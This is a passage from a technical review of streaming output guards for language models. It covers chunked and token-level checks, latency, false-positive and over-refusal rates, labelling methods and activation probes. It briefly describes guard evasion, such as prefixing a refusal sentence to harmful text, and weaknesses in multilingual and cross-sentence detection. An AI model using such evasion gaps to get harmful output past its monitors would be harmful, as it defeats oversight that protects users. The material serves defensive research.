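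SentGuard's training should discourage this shortcut. StreamSafe contains safe and unsafe answers to the same or similar requests and labels the text before the harm as safe, and the guard's instructions tell it not to judge the question. A guard that looked only at the question would also produce many false positives. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected 41,944 prompts with answers from seven open-weight models and found that labels for the prompt and for the answer agreed only 50.46% of the time, barely above chance.

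SentGuard wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe answers on average, which suggests that its decisions depend on the text of the answers. But detection within two chunks is weak evidence of how it would perform on answers like the one in the earlier example, where the harm begins at token 200.

The 7.41% is a streaming false-positive rate, the share of safe answers that the guard flags at any point. This is a stricter standard than judging the complete text once. If each answer had 16 independent checks, a 7.41% rate would correspond to an error rate of about 0.5% per check. On three of the five test sets, SentGuard had the lowest or second-lowest rate of the guards tested.

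Some of these errors may reflect disputed labels. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 made across several test sets, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, with some overlap. About two thirds were genuine mistakes by the guard.

In the earlier example of a million answers, 100 of them harmful, a 7.41% false-positive rate would stop about 74,000 safe answers while the classifier caught about 90 harmful ones. The rate should be lower in a real service, because safety test sets contain far more sensitive material than ordinary traffic. It would have to be about 74 times lower to match the 0.1% assumed in that example.

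### When the user notices the delay

The guard works while the generator is writing, so a check causes no extra wait if it takes less time than writing the next chunk. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of chunks, v the generator's speed in tokens per second and D the time for one check. Writing the answer takes N/v, and the next chunk takes N/(M·v) on average. If the generator pauses for each check, the total time is

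N/v + M · D

If it keeps writing, the total time is

N/v + (M − 1) · max(0, D − N/(M·v)) + D

The middle term is the time each check continues after the generator has finished writing the next chunk. The final D remains because the generator has nothing left to write while the guard checks the last chunk.

With 16 chunks and 36 ms per check, pausing for each check adds 576 ms. With overlap, the developers calculated an overhead of 36 ms at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second, because even at 160, a 10-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, longer than a check. Writing a chunk and checking it take equal time at about 278 tokens per second. At 320, each chunk takes 31.25 ms to write, 4.75 ms less than a check. The developers report a total overhead of 102.5 ms at that speed. The formula gives 107.25 ms with 15 late checks, and the published figure matches a calculation with 14.

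A token-level guard has to meet the same condition in much less time. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 22 to 24 ms per token on an NVIDIA H100, so it can keep up with a generator only up to about 42 to 45 tokens per second. At 80 tokens per second it would fall behind unless it processed several tokens at once or ran on faster software, which Lenin and colleagues consider achievable. SentGuard's check is slower, but it can take as long as the generator needs to produce ten tokens.

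These overheads are based on when the last word arrives. At 80 tokens per second, a system with SentGuard shows its first words about 150 ms later than an unguarded stream, because it must first complete and check a chunk. With real sentences of 20 tokens, the difference would be about 275 ms. Most users would hardly notice either delay.

SentGuard's developers calculated its overheads by replaying test answers as simulated traces, using the average time per check. They did not include server load, when checks from many users compete for the same hardware. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how check times vary. It describes a guard built at Uber to keep customer-facing agents within their assigned tasks, and reports times for single calls on one accelerator at 5 to 50 requests per second. Half the calls finished within 19 to 25 ms, 90% within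 57 to 61 ms, and 99% within 77 to 104 ms, not counting network or application delays.

If SentGuard's times had the same spread, nearly every check would still finish within the 125 ms that a chunk takes at 80 tokens per second. At 160 tokens per second, the slowest few percent would take longer than a chunk. An answer with 16 checks has about a 15% chance of including at least one from the slowest 1%. One late check in the middle of an answer delays a chunk by a few hundredths of a second, and the guard can catch up during the following chunks. Sustained overload is worse because the queue keeps growing and the text on the screen falls further behind.

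### The computation behind a hidden check

Checks use hardware even when nobody notices them. In the simplest implementation, the guard rereads the answer from the beginning each time, so it reads 10 tokens at the first check, 20 at the second and 160 at the sixteenth. For a 160-token answer, that adds up to 1,360 tokens of reading. The total grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, so a 600-token answer would require 60 checks and 18,300 tokens of reading.

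*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) measured the same growth in a much simpler guard that searches for fixed text patterns. With 64-character chunks, rescanning the whole prefix each time took about four times as long when the text doubled in length, while a version that remembered its progress took about twice as long. For 16,384 characters, rescanning took 96.6 ms and the other version took 30.2 ms. With 512-character chunks, however, rescanning was faster, at 12.4 ms compared with 29.4 ms, because there were fewer scans and each one used a highly optimised search.

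For a language model, rereading the prompt adds even more computation. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter generator answers a 200-token prompt with 160 tokens, which takes about 50 trillion operations by the estimate used earlier. A 4-billion-parameter guard that rereads everything at each of 16 checks processes 4,560 tokens and uses 36 trillion operations, adding 72%. A guard with a KV cache processes each of the 360 tokens once and adds about 6%. The first guard needs about 13 times as much computation as the second, though users may not notice a difference as long as each check finishes in time.

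SentGuard's input format works well with caching. The instructions come first, then the question, then the answer so far, so most of the text stays the same from one check to the next. Only the new chunk and a short closing marker need fresh processing. Pal and colleagues also use caching. Their guard reuses stored results for a fixed preamble that makes up about 93% of its input.

The guard's own output can also add a lot of computation. SentGuard writes its verdict first and then a short explanation with a risk level and the type of harm, up to 64 tokens in all. Sixteen outputs of that length would come to 1,024 tokens, over six times as many as the answer. The system can stop the guard after the verdict or let the explanation arrive later. *Protect* (2025) describes the second option for another guard, where the system acts on the label immediately and saves the explanation for audits.

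FriendliAI describes the released SentGuard model as using the reverse order, with the explanation before the verdict. If the explanation takes 40 tokens and the guard writes 300 tokens per second, the system waits an extra 133 ms for every verdict, more than the 125 ms the generator needs for a chunk. An operator would have to measure the released model before relying on the 36 ms figure.

Frequent checks also limit how many users one machine can serve. At 80 tokens per second and 10 tokens per chunk, each active stream needs eight checks per second. The highest load that Pal and colleagues tested, 50 requests per second on one accelerator, would cover about six such streams. The accelerator was less than 65% busy at that load, so the actual limit is higher. A single check at the end of each answer would require far less capacity.

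Stopping early offsets some of this extra computation on unsafe answers, where the generator skips 64 to 451 tokens on average. Since nearly all answers are safe, whether this saves more computation than the guard uses depends largely on the share of harmful traffic, as the comparison on one workload shows later.

### Code, lists and other languages

Splitting at sentence boundaries works best in ordinary prose. SentGuard's splitter makes no exception for decimals, abbreviations, web addresses or code, so it cuts "2.5 grams" after "2." and sends the guard an incomplete quantity. Because the guard reads the whole prefix, it can still read the full number when the next chunk arrives. The early cut mostly causes an unnecessary check and a verdict based on misleading text.

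Text without punctuation causes the opposite problem, because the system keeps collecting tokens until it finds a boundary. At 80 tokens per second, 100 tokens of code without a comma or full stop would freeze the stream for 1.25 seconds. Items in a bulleted list often have no final punctuation either. The splitter that produced StreamSafe's partial answers dropped any text after the last punctuation mark, so it would have removed an unpunctuated command at the end of an answer. A live system needs a rule for this remaining text, because it could be the most dangerous part.

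Mellea's software handles the remainder in a separate step at the end of the stream, and developers can write their own splitting rules. The tutorial's example for numbered lists treats each line as a chunk. An operator could also set a maximum length, such as 40 tokens, and run a check there if no boundary has appeared. The operator would then use fixed-size chunks, as NVIDIA does, only for text that has no natural breaks.

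However, FriendliAI warns that the timing of detection depends on how the software splits the text. Its sample code for SentGuard splits at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks but not at commas, so the chunks are longer than those in the developers' tests. The guard therefore runs fewer checks, the wait for each one is longer, and more text gets through when it misses something.

Some languages need a different splitter. Hindi traditionally ends sentences with a vertical bar, which is not among SentGuard's boundary marks, and Thai usually has no mark at the end of a sentence. According to FriendliAI, common splitters that ignore Chinese punctuation also fail on Chinese text. *Segment Any Text* (2024) presents a model that finds sentence boundaries in 85 languages without relying on punctuation. A system could run this model before the guard, but that would add processing time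 to every chunk.

A better splitter would not solve the whole problem. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 judges every token, so it needs no sentence boundaries, but it still missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 12.0% in Thai, compared with 4.6% in English. SentGuard was trained mostly on English with some Chinese, and FriendliAI says its performance in other languages is uncharacterised.

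### Harm that builds up across sentences

SentGuard reads the whole prefix, so it can connect facts that are far apart, such as the chemical at token 30 and the quantity at token 420 in the earlier example, if the conversation fits within the 2,048 tokens it was trained to handle. But by the time the quantity appears, the user already has the chemical's name and every step in between, so the system can withhold only the last chunk.

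Frost examined this limit for text patterns. A guard that blocks an answer only after finding two patterns should check each new chunk before releasing it, so that the chunk completing the pair never reaches the user. This works well when the last piece is essential, such as the final digits of a password, but less well for instructions, where a reader may be able to guess or look up a missing step.

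The meaning of a sentence can also depend on what comes later. For *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before an answer. In these traces, the models had gone along with harmful requests. The researchers count a warning that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution as a sign of caution if a refusal follows, but as a disclaimer that gives cover to harmful instructions if those follow instead. They labelled each sentence with the full trace in view, which a streaming guard never has.

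An answer's opening sentences can lead a guard to block harmless text or pass harmful text. SentGuard may stop a harmless answer that first describes a dangerous topic and then declines to help, and FriendliAI says this can happen even under the loose policy. Lenin and colleagues found that attackers could evade an earlier version of their guard by putting one sentence of refusal in front of a harmful answer, so they added examples of this pattern to the training data.

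*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, so it can intervene before harmful text appears. The paper reports more timely interventions and fewer missed harmful answers than with a comparable guard trained to find the exact point where harm begins. If StreamGuard wrongly predicts harm, it will stop an answer that would have stayed safe.

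The alternative is to wait for more text. Mishra and colleagues found that classifiers needed about a third of an answer to tell harmful answers from safe ones almost as well as they could with the full text. For a 600-token answer, that is 200 tokens, ten times what SentGuard typically reads before it stops an unsafe answer. Holding back that much text would bring back the 2.75-second wait of the larger buffer.

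## Judging unfinished text at every token

To train a guard that scores the answer after every token, developers need the right score for every prefix, but most safety datasets record only whether the whole answer was harmful.

### One label for a whole answer

FineHarm, a dataset of answers from language models, includes a prompt with four requests: sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to break into someone's private email, and suggest a healthy breakfast. The model sorts the numbers, writes the poem, gives the hacking steps, and finishes with an omelette recipe. The answer as a whole is harmful. If a second model wrote the same list and poem but declined the third request, its answer would be safe, even though the first 140 words or so would match the harmful answer exactly.

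Consider two training answers that open with the same harmless poem about the ocean, where only one answer turns out harmful. If developers copy each answer's label to all of its tokens, they train the guard on the poem once as harmful text and once as safe text. Binary cross-entropy is lowest when the guard's score for the poem equals the share of training answers with this opening that turn out harmful, which is 0.5 here. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 would then stop the poem.

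*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises copied labels because they mark harmless openings as unsafe. In FineHarm's harmful answers to harmful prompts, a language model classified only 46% of the sentences as harmful, so a copied label would be wrong for more than half of them.

Copied labels make more sense for a guard that predicts how the answer will end, as in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. A score of 0.5 for the poem is then correct if half of such answers turn harmful. The share would be much lower in a real service, because most generators usually refuse to explain how to hack an email account. Datasets also rarely contain both versions of an answer, so a guard can do well in training by reading only the prompt, as an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 did.

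Asking people to mark the first harmful token is expensive, and they often disagree. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) say they had annotators mark sentences instead because agreement on tokens was low. In one of their examples, a user asks how to give themselves carbon monoxide poisoning. The first sentence of the answer lists common sources of the gas, as a safety leaflet would, and the second turns to methods. The annotators marked the second, but someone could reasonably argue for the first.

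### Why one false alarm is enough

A single false flag can stop a safe answer. At the previous section's error rate of 0.1% per check, and assuming errors are independent, a guard that checks every token would stop 45% of safe 600-token answers.

Token-level guards therefore usually wait for more than one flag. Qwen3Guard-Stream acts after two flagged tokens in a row. The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) stops the answer at the k-th flagged token, even if the flags are far apart. Its main tests used k = 4. The table shows how many safe answers each rule would stop, assuming the same error rate of 0.1% per token.

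| Stopping rule | 600-token answer | 2,400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 45% | 91% |
| Two flags in a row | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Four flags in total | 0.3% | 22% |

The running count never resets, so a long answer can collect enough false flags to reach the limit. An operator who expects long answers could raise k or count only the flags in the last hundred tokens or so.

Real errors come in clusters, which makes both rules less effective than the table suggests. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops at the word "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. Such a word can raise the score for several tokens. Suppose the guard still flags 0.1% of tokens, but each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another on the next token. Stopping at one flag would then end 26% of safe 600-token answers, and waiting for two in a row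 would still end 14%.

The best rule also depends on how the training data is labeled. SCM's labels mark only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, so words like "the" and "of" interrupt a run of flags, and a running count works better than requiring consecutive flags. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels mark every token after the harm begins, so a rule requiring two flags in a row is easy to meet and lets through only one extra token.

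### Labelling the words in harmful sentences

*From Judgment to Interference* introduced SCM and FineHarm in June 2025. To build FineHarm, the researchers started with about 43,600 answers, some from the public WildGuard dataset and some from a model without safety training. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled each sentence. The researchers kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign answer only if it had none, which left about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Within each harmful sentence, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless.

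This method is crude because it labels "password" as harmful in one sentence and harmless in another. But it worked better than two alternatives in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter guard. The first alternative compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored one and marked the tokens whose probabilities differed greatly. The second asked a language model to make the answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. The guard's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and benign answers, was 97.9 with labels based on parts of speech, 89.9 with the first alternative and 92.8 with the second.

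SCM has one scorer for individual tokens and another for the complete answer. Training minimises

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

where L_tok and L_hol are the cross-entropy losses of the two scorers, and α and β are weights. The third term makes the scorers agree:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

Here c_hol is the score for the complete answer and c_tok is the highest score of any token. The penalty is large when c_hol is close to 1 and c_tok is close to 0, meaning that the answer as a whole scores as harmful but none of its tokens do. When c_hol is 0, the penalty is zero whatever the token scores are, so the term mainly trains the token scorer to flag more. Without the term, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%, but passed 99.3% of benign ones instead of 97.7%. After training, the developers remove the scorer for complete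 answers, because a streaming guard never has a complete answer to score.

SCM's macro F1 was 95.6 with 0.5 billion parameters, 97.9 with 1.5 billion and 97.5 with 7 billion. On average, SCM read 18% of a harmful answer before stopping it, or roughly 75 words of a typical harmful answer in FineHarm. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

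Most of SCM's advantage comes from training it to judge unfinished text. The researchers also trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter guard on complete answers and ran it on every prefix. Even when set to stop an answer only after ten tokens with scores of at least 0.9, this guard passed just 63% of benign answers.

Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful (precision) from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. With FineHarm's mix of answers, these figures imply that about 15% of benign answers were stopped at k = 1 and about 1.5% at k = 10. The researchers suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

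The test was probably easier than real use because its answers come from FineHarm, a filtered set. The researchers began with 29,564 benign answers, and only 16,245 remain. The filter removed benign answers with any sentence that the language model considered harmful or sensitive, which are the ones a guard is most likely to stop by mistake.

### Finding the token where harm begins

Zhao and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard-Stream in 2025. They trained it on token labels that change once in each harmful answer, from safe to the label of the whole answer. They located each change with an automatic two-step method.

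First, several language models continue the answer from each prefix, producing continuations called rollouts. Another guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen, classifies each completed text, and the prefix becomes a candidate if at least 85% of the texts are rated unsafe or controversial. In pilot experiments, this threshold agreed well with human judgments.

Rollouts alone would put the boundary too early, because language models may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. In the second step, a 235-billion-parameter model therefore judges only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The boundary is the first token at which both tests indicate harm. In the answer with four tasks, the rollouts might flag the phrase that introduces the hacking steps, but the second judge should not flag the text until the steps themselves begin.

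The guard is a Qwen3 language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and extra output layers called heads. One pair of heads classifies the user's prompt once it is complete, and another classifies the answer after each token. In each pair, one head estimates how serious the harm is and the other identifies its type, such as violence or copyright violation.

The three severity levels are safe, controversial and unsafe. To find controversial examples, the team trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe data, so that some flagged more text than others, and then applied them to data they had not trained on. The team labelled examples controversial when the models disagreed. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

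The choice of mode matters more for prompts than for answers. For the 8-billion-parameter version, switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 74.0 to 80.3 on one set of prompts and lowered it from 85.7 to 75.5 on another, because the two datasets use different standards for what counts as unsafe. F1 averaged 80.4 in strict mode and 80.2 in loose mode across six sets of answers.

A classifier that judges only the prefix is somewhat less accurate. Zhao and colleagues report that its F1 is about two points lower than that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads the complete text. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter versions scored 81.1 with the prefix and 83.9 with the complete text.

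Zhao and colleagues tested the guard's timing on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in almost 86% of them. It was slower on 569 examples that also included the model's reasoning, detecting the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of them. Models often discuss a harmful request at length in their reasoning before deciding what to do, which may be why the start of the harmful content is harder to find.

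The guard also stops many harmless answers on sensitive subjects. On four test sets of requests that sound dangerous but are not, Wang and colleagues measured an average over-refusal rate of 28.4% for the smallest version and 11.4% for the largest.

### Predicting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, which *Predict, Don't React* presented in April 2026, also learns from rollouts, but without a boundary. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, it estimates

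V = E[O(x, prefix + continuation)]

where O is a safety judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed answer, and E is the average over plausible continuations. The researchers approximate this average with 16 rollouts per prefix, four from each of four models in the Llama and Qwen families. The judge is Qwen3Guard. The average becomes the training target for that prefix, and the last token of the answer gets the true label of the whole answer.

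The prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a guard trained on boundaries may still classify it as safe. If nearly all continuations give instructions, StreamGuard's target for the prefix is close to 1. The next table compares the two kinds of labels, assuming both methods use the same 16 rollouts and the judge scores each one 0 or 1.

| Harmful rollouts out of 16 | Qwen3Guard-Stream's label | StreamGuard's target |
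|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 0.06 |
| 8 | Safe | 0.50 |
| 12 | Safe | 0.75 |
| 14 | Unsafe, if the prefix is already harmful | 0.88 |
| 16 | Unsafe, if the prefix is already harmful | 1.00 |

In use, StreamGuard stops an answer after two consecutive scores above 0.5, so even with perfect predictions it could stop an answer that had nearly a 50% chance of staying safe.

The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard reached an average F1 of 81.9 on six sets of answers, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size in strict mode. More than half of the difference comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scored 69.2 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 64.6. Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 1.7 points higher on HarmBench. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 81.0, so StreamGuard's lead over the best Qwen model is only 0.9 points.

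The two guards differ in more than their labels. StreamGuard starts from a Llama model and trains on the official training data of three of the six test sets, which may bring its judgments closer to those sets' definitions of harm. A fair test of the labelling method would require training the same model on the same answers, once with each kind of label.

StreamGuard's labels are easier to reuse because they are attached to pieces of text rather than token numbers. Language models divide text into tokens differently, so a boundary at token 57 for one model may fall in the middle of a token for another. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, trained on labels made for Llama, reached an average F1 of 81.3. Labelling only every eighth token gave almost the same results as labelling many more, and it greatly reduces the compute needed for rollouts.

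The guard is fast enough for most generators. On an NVIDIA H100, the 8-billion-parameter version takes 9.5 ms per decision and the smallest takes 2.4 ms. A generator running at 80 tokens per second produces a token every 12.5 ms, so all versions keep up. If a decision takes r milliseconds and the generator takes g milliseconds per token, about ⌈r/g⌉ − 1 further tokens can reach the user before the system acts on a flag. For the 8-billion-parameter guard and a Llama generator of the same size, r/g is 0.97, which leaves almost no room for delay.

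### Guards without token labels

A guard that gives only a final verdict on a complete answer may still detect harmful passages as it reads. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to turn Qwen3Guard-Gen into a streaming guard without token-level labels. It reads the guard's own activations, whereas the probes in the next section read the generator's.

Activations are hard to interpret because each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts them into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. These entries, called features, often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as violence or private data. Fang and colleagues ran safe and unsafe examples through the guard, recorded the highest value of each feature in each example, and calculated

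s_j = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

for each feature j. Suppose a feature averages 5 in unsafe examples and 1 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Its score is 4/3, or about 1.3. If the standard deviations were 6 and 2, the score would be only 0.5, because the feature would be a less reliable sign of harm.

NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. After each new token, it multiplies each feature's current value by s_j, sums the results, and stops the generator if the total exceeds a threshold. Changing the policy requires selecting features again, which is much less work than labelling tokens and retraining. The method still requires a trained autoencoder and a guard that learned from more than a million labelled examples, although Fang and colleagues call it "training-free".

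NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. Almost all of the improvement comes from one of the three sets.

| Test set | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

All the other guards in the comparison scored between 41 and 64 on SafeRLHF, including the one whose activations NExT-Guard reads. A jump of 25 points on one dataset and a loss on another suggests that NExT-Guard matched SafeRLHF's definition of harm rather than being generally better at finding harmful text. The examples used to select features came from the training data of existing safety datasets, which could explain the match. Fang and colleagues also applied the method to an ordinary Qwen model not trained as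 a guard, and it scored between 80 and 85 on all three datasets.

Wei and colleagues also avoid token labels, but their guard improves its own labels during training. In the first pass through the data, every token of a harmful answer has the target 1. The system records how the guard's score changes over the answer and treats each rise as a sign that harm is beginning. In the next pass, the target for token t is

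q_t = β + (1 − β) · c_t

where c_t is the share of the total rise that has occurred by token t, and β decreases from one pass to the next. Suppose the score rose by 0.2 at token 30 and by 0.6 at token 200. At β = 0.5, the target is 0.5 before token 30, 0.625 until token 200, and 1 after that. As β falls, the target for the opening falls with it. This could fail if the guard relies on the prompt from the start, because its score would then be high throughout and there would be no later rise to learn from.

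### Detecting harm or forecasting it

If an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must", a detector waits for the next words, while a forecaster may stop the answer immediately. Stopping there keeps the user from seeing any instructions that would have followed, but it cuts off a harmless answer if the next words would have been "get a licence as a demolition engineer".

How likely harm has to be before stopping is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the answer turns harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful answer continue, and C the cost of stopping a safe one. If the system has to decide now, it should stop when

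p · H > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + H)

If letting a harmful answer through is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the guard should block when the probability of harm exceeds 0.5. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01. This ratio differs between subjects, so a single threshold for all of them makes little sense. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) has a separate threshold for each category of harm.

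A system rarely has to judge an unfinished answer immediately. If it checks each token before showing it, it can wait for the next one at no risk, as long as the guard detects harm when it appears. Forecasting harm is more useful when the system shows text immediately, or when a detector needs several harmful tokens to flag harm reliably. It also helps when no single sentence is clearly harmful but the answer is heading towards a complete set of harmful instructions.

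The accuracy of a forecast depends on the rollouts behind it. If the models that write the rollouts comply with harmful requests more often than the real generator does, the guard will overestimate the danger. In StreamGuard's tests, with rollouts from a small Llama model only, the guard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers on time and 5.2% of safe answers on XSTest. With rollouts from a small Qwen model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%.

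How the 16 scores are combined also matters. The researchers compared their average with a more cautious target, which takes the score of the most harmful rollout, and a more permissive one, which takes the score of the least harmful. "On time" means before the end of the first harmful sentence.

| Target | Stopped on time | Missed | Safe answers stopped (XSTest) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
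| Most harmful rollout | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Least harmful rollout | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Judging an unfinished answer by its most harmful rollout instead of the average stops another 2.5% of harmful answers on time, but it also stops 50% more safe answers than before. Since nearly all real answers are safe, this change would leave most operators worse off, except on the most dangerous subjects.

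A forecast can also prevent false alarms. In FreoStream, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream raises the first flag. A second process then predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the generator only if both judge the answer unsafe. This lowered the average over-refusal rate from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the jailbreak success rate rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%.

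The generator keeps writing while this second process runs, so the system must either hold back the new text or risk exposing users to more unsafe text. The reasoning can be up to 1,024 tokens long, which would take 3.4 seconds at 300 tokens per second. In that time, a generator running at 80 tokens per second would write another 273 tokens.

### What the benchmarks measure

The StreamGuard paper tests timing on the same 813 answers the Qwen team used. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time, stopped 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9% on time, stopped 2.2% late and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard stopped more answers on time because it missed fewer. Among the answers each guard caught, the share stopped on time was nearly equal, at 97.4% for StreamGuard and 97.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

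This test cannot show whether forecasting reduces exposure. In 91% of the answers, the first sentence is already harmful, so a forecaster has almost no harmless text in which to predict the harm. All 813 answers are harmful and early flags get full credit, as in the sentence-level tests, so a guard that stopped every answer at the second token would get a perfect score. It would also score about 91% for flags within the marked sentence, above Qwen3Guard-Stream's 86%. The Qwen team also removed answers on which annotators disagreed, so the test leaves out the cases where the two approaches would probably differ most.

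Tests on safe answers reveal a guard that stops everything, but they do not settle the dispute either. On XSTest, StreamGuard stopped 4.5% of safe answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 4.6% in strict mode. Qwen3Guard-Stream's loose mode stopped 5.4%, although strict mode should flag everything that loose mode does and more. With that 0.8-point gap unexplained, the 0.1-point difference between the two guards means little.

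Fang and colleagues tested for premature stops more directly by having annotators mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and comparing its position with the point where each guard stopped. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop too early, while NExT-Guard's stops had nearly the same distribution as the human marks. So early stopping is a problem for detectors as well, even though their labels are supposed to prevent it. But the researchers chose answers in which the harmful part was easy to locate, and similar distributions do not show that NExT-Guard stopped each answer in the right place, since early stops on some answers could offset late stops on others.

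A better test would have the same generator continue each answer many times from the point where the guard stopped it. If 95% of the continuations were harmful, the early stop would be justified, but if only 30% were, the guard would mostly be stopping safe answers. The prompts should come from ordinary traffic as well as attacks, because a guard that predicts harm accurately for jailbreaks may greatly overestimate the risk in answering a pharmacist's question about overdoses.

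## Cheap checks that reuse the generator's own computation

SentGuard, Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are separate language models, so each has to process text that the generator has just processed. In the first example of this kind, which used an 8-billion-parameter guard, this added 11% to the total computation. The generator's intermediate results already contain much of the information a guard needs, such as what the prompt asks for and what the answer is about, and a much smaller classifier can extract it.

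### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers representing the token, adds information from earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations. A large model has dozens of layers, each producing several thousand numbers per token.

A probe is a very small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

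p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of activations for token t, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is called a logit, and σ turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, −3 becomes about 5%, and +3 becomes about 95%. Training adjusts w and b but not the generator.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the computation needed to check a generator with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer has about 188,000 weights and needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 377,000 operations per token. A guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 21,000 times as many. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 600-token answer, the guard would use 20.8 trillion operations and the probe about one billion.

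A probe also saves time. It can score a token while the generator is computing the next one, whereas a separate guard needs at least one pass of its own after the token appears. A system that delays its output by one token could therefore check every token before showing it, with almost no slowdown.

### Training a probe on unfinished answers

Giving every part of a harmful answer the whole answer's label trains a probe, or any other guard that scores prefixes, to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues kept labels for whole exchanges but changed how much each position counts during training.

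They first smooth the logits by averaging the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If the word "overdose" in a leaflet about prevention gets a logit of +10 and the 15 tokens before it each get −3, the average is about −2.2, a probability of 10%. The word alone does not trigger a flag, which requires a run of suspicious tokens.

The loss for an answer with the label y is then a weighted sum over all positions from the sixteenth onwards:

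L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

The weights add up to 1, and positions with higher logits get more weight. The temperature τ controls how much more. A very low τ puts almost all the weight on the position with the highest logit, while a very high τ spreads it almost equally across positions. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

For example, a harmful answer might have smoothed logits of −4 at 200 positions in its harmless opening and +3 at 50 later positions. With equal weights, the opening would get 80% of the weight and cause nearly all of the loss, so training would raise its scores. With the new weights, the opening gets 0.4% of the weight, so the probe can rate it as safe with almost no penalty.

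In a safe answer, the same weights emphasize false alarms. If one position has a smoothed logit of +3 and the other 249 have −4, that one position gets about four fifths of the weight. This suits streaming, where one flagged stretch is enough to stop an answer. Training for the first Constitutional Classifiers shifted gradually to the running maximum for the same purpose. The softer weighting lets several positions affect learning at once, which probably makes training more stable.

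However, the loss does little to encourage early flags. If a harmful passage has 400 tokens and the probe gives high scores only to the last 50, those 50 get nearly all the weight, and missing the rest adds little to the loss.

In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window:

e_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · e_{t−1}

The running average requires the system to store only one number, e, instead of the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues chose it for convenience and did not try it during training. With α at about 0.12, its average lookback is about the same as the window's. If the logits jump from −4 to +4 when harm begins, the running average rises above zero after six tokens, and the window's average after nine. At 80 tokens per second, neither delay is much more than a tenth of a second. A ten-token buffer would keep those tokens from reaching the user.

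### What the ablations found

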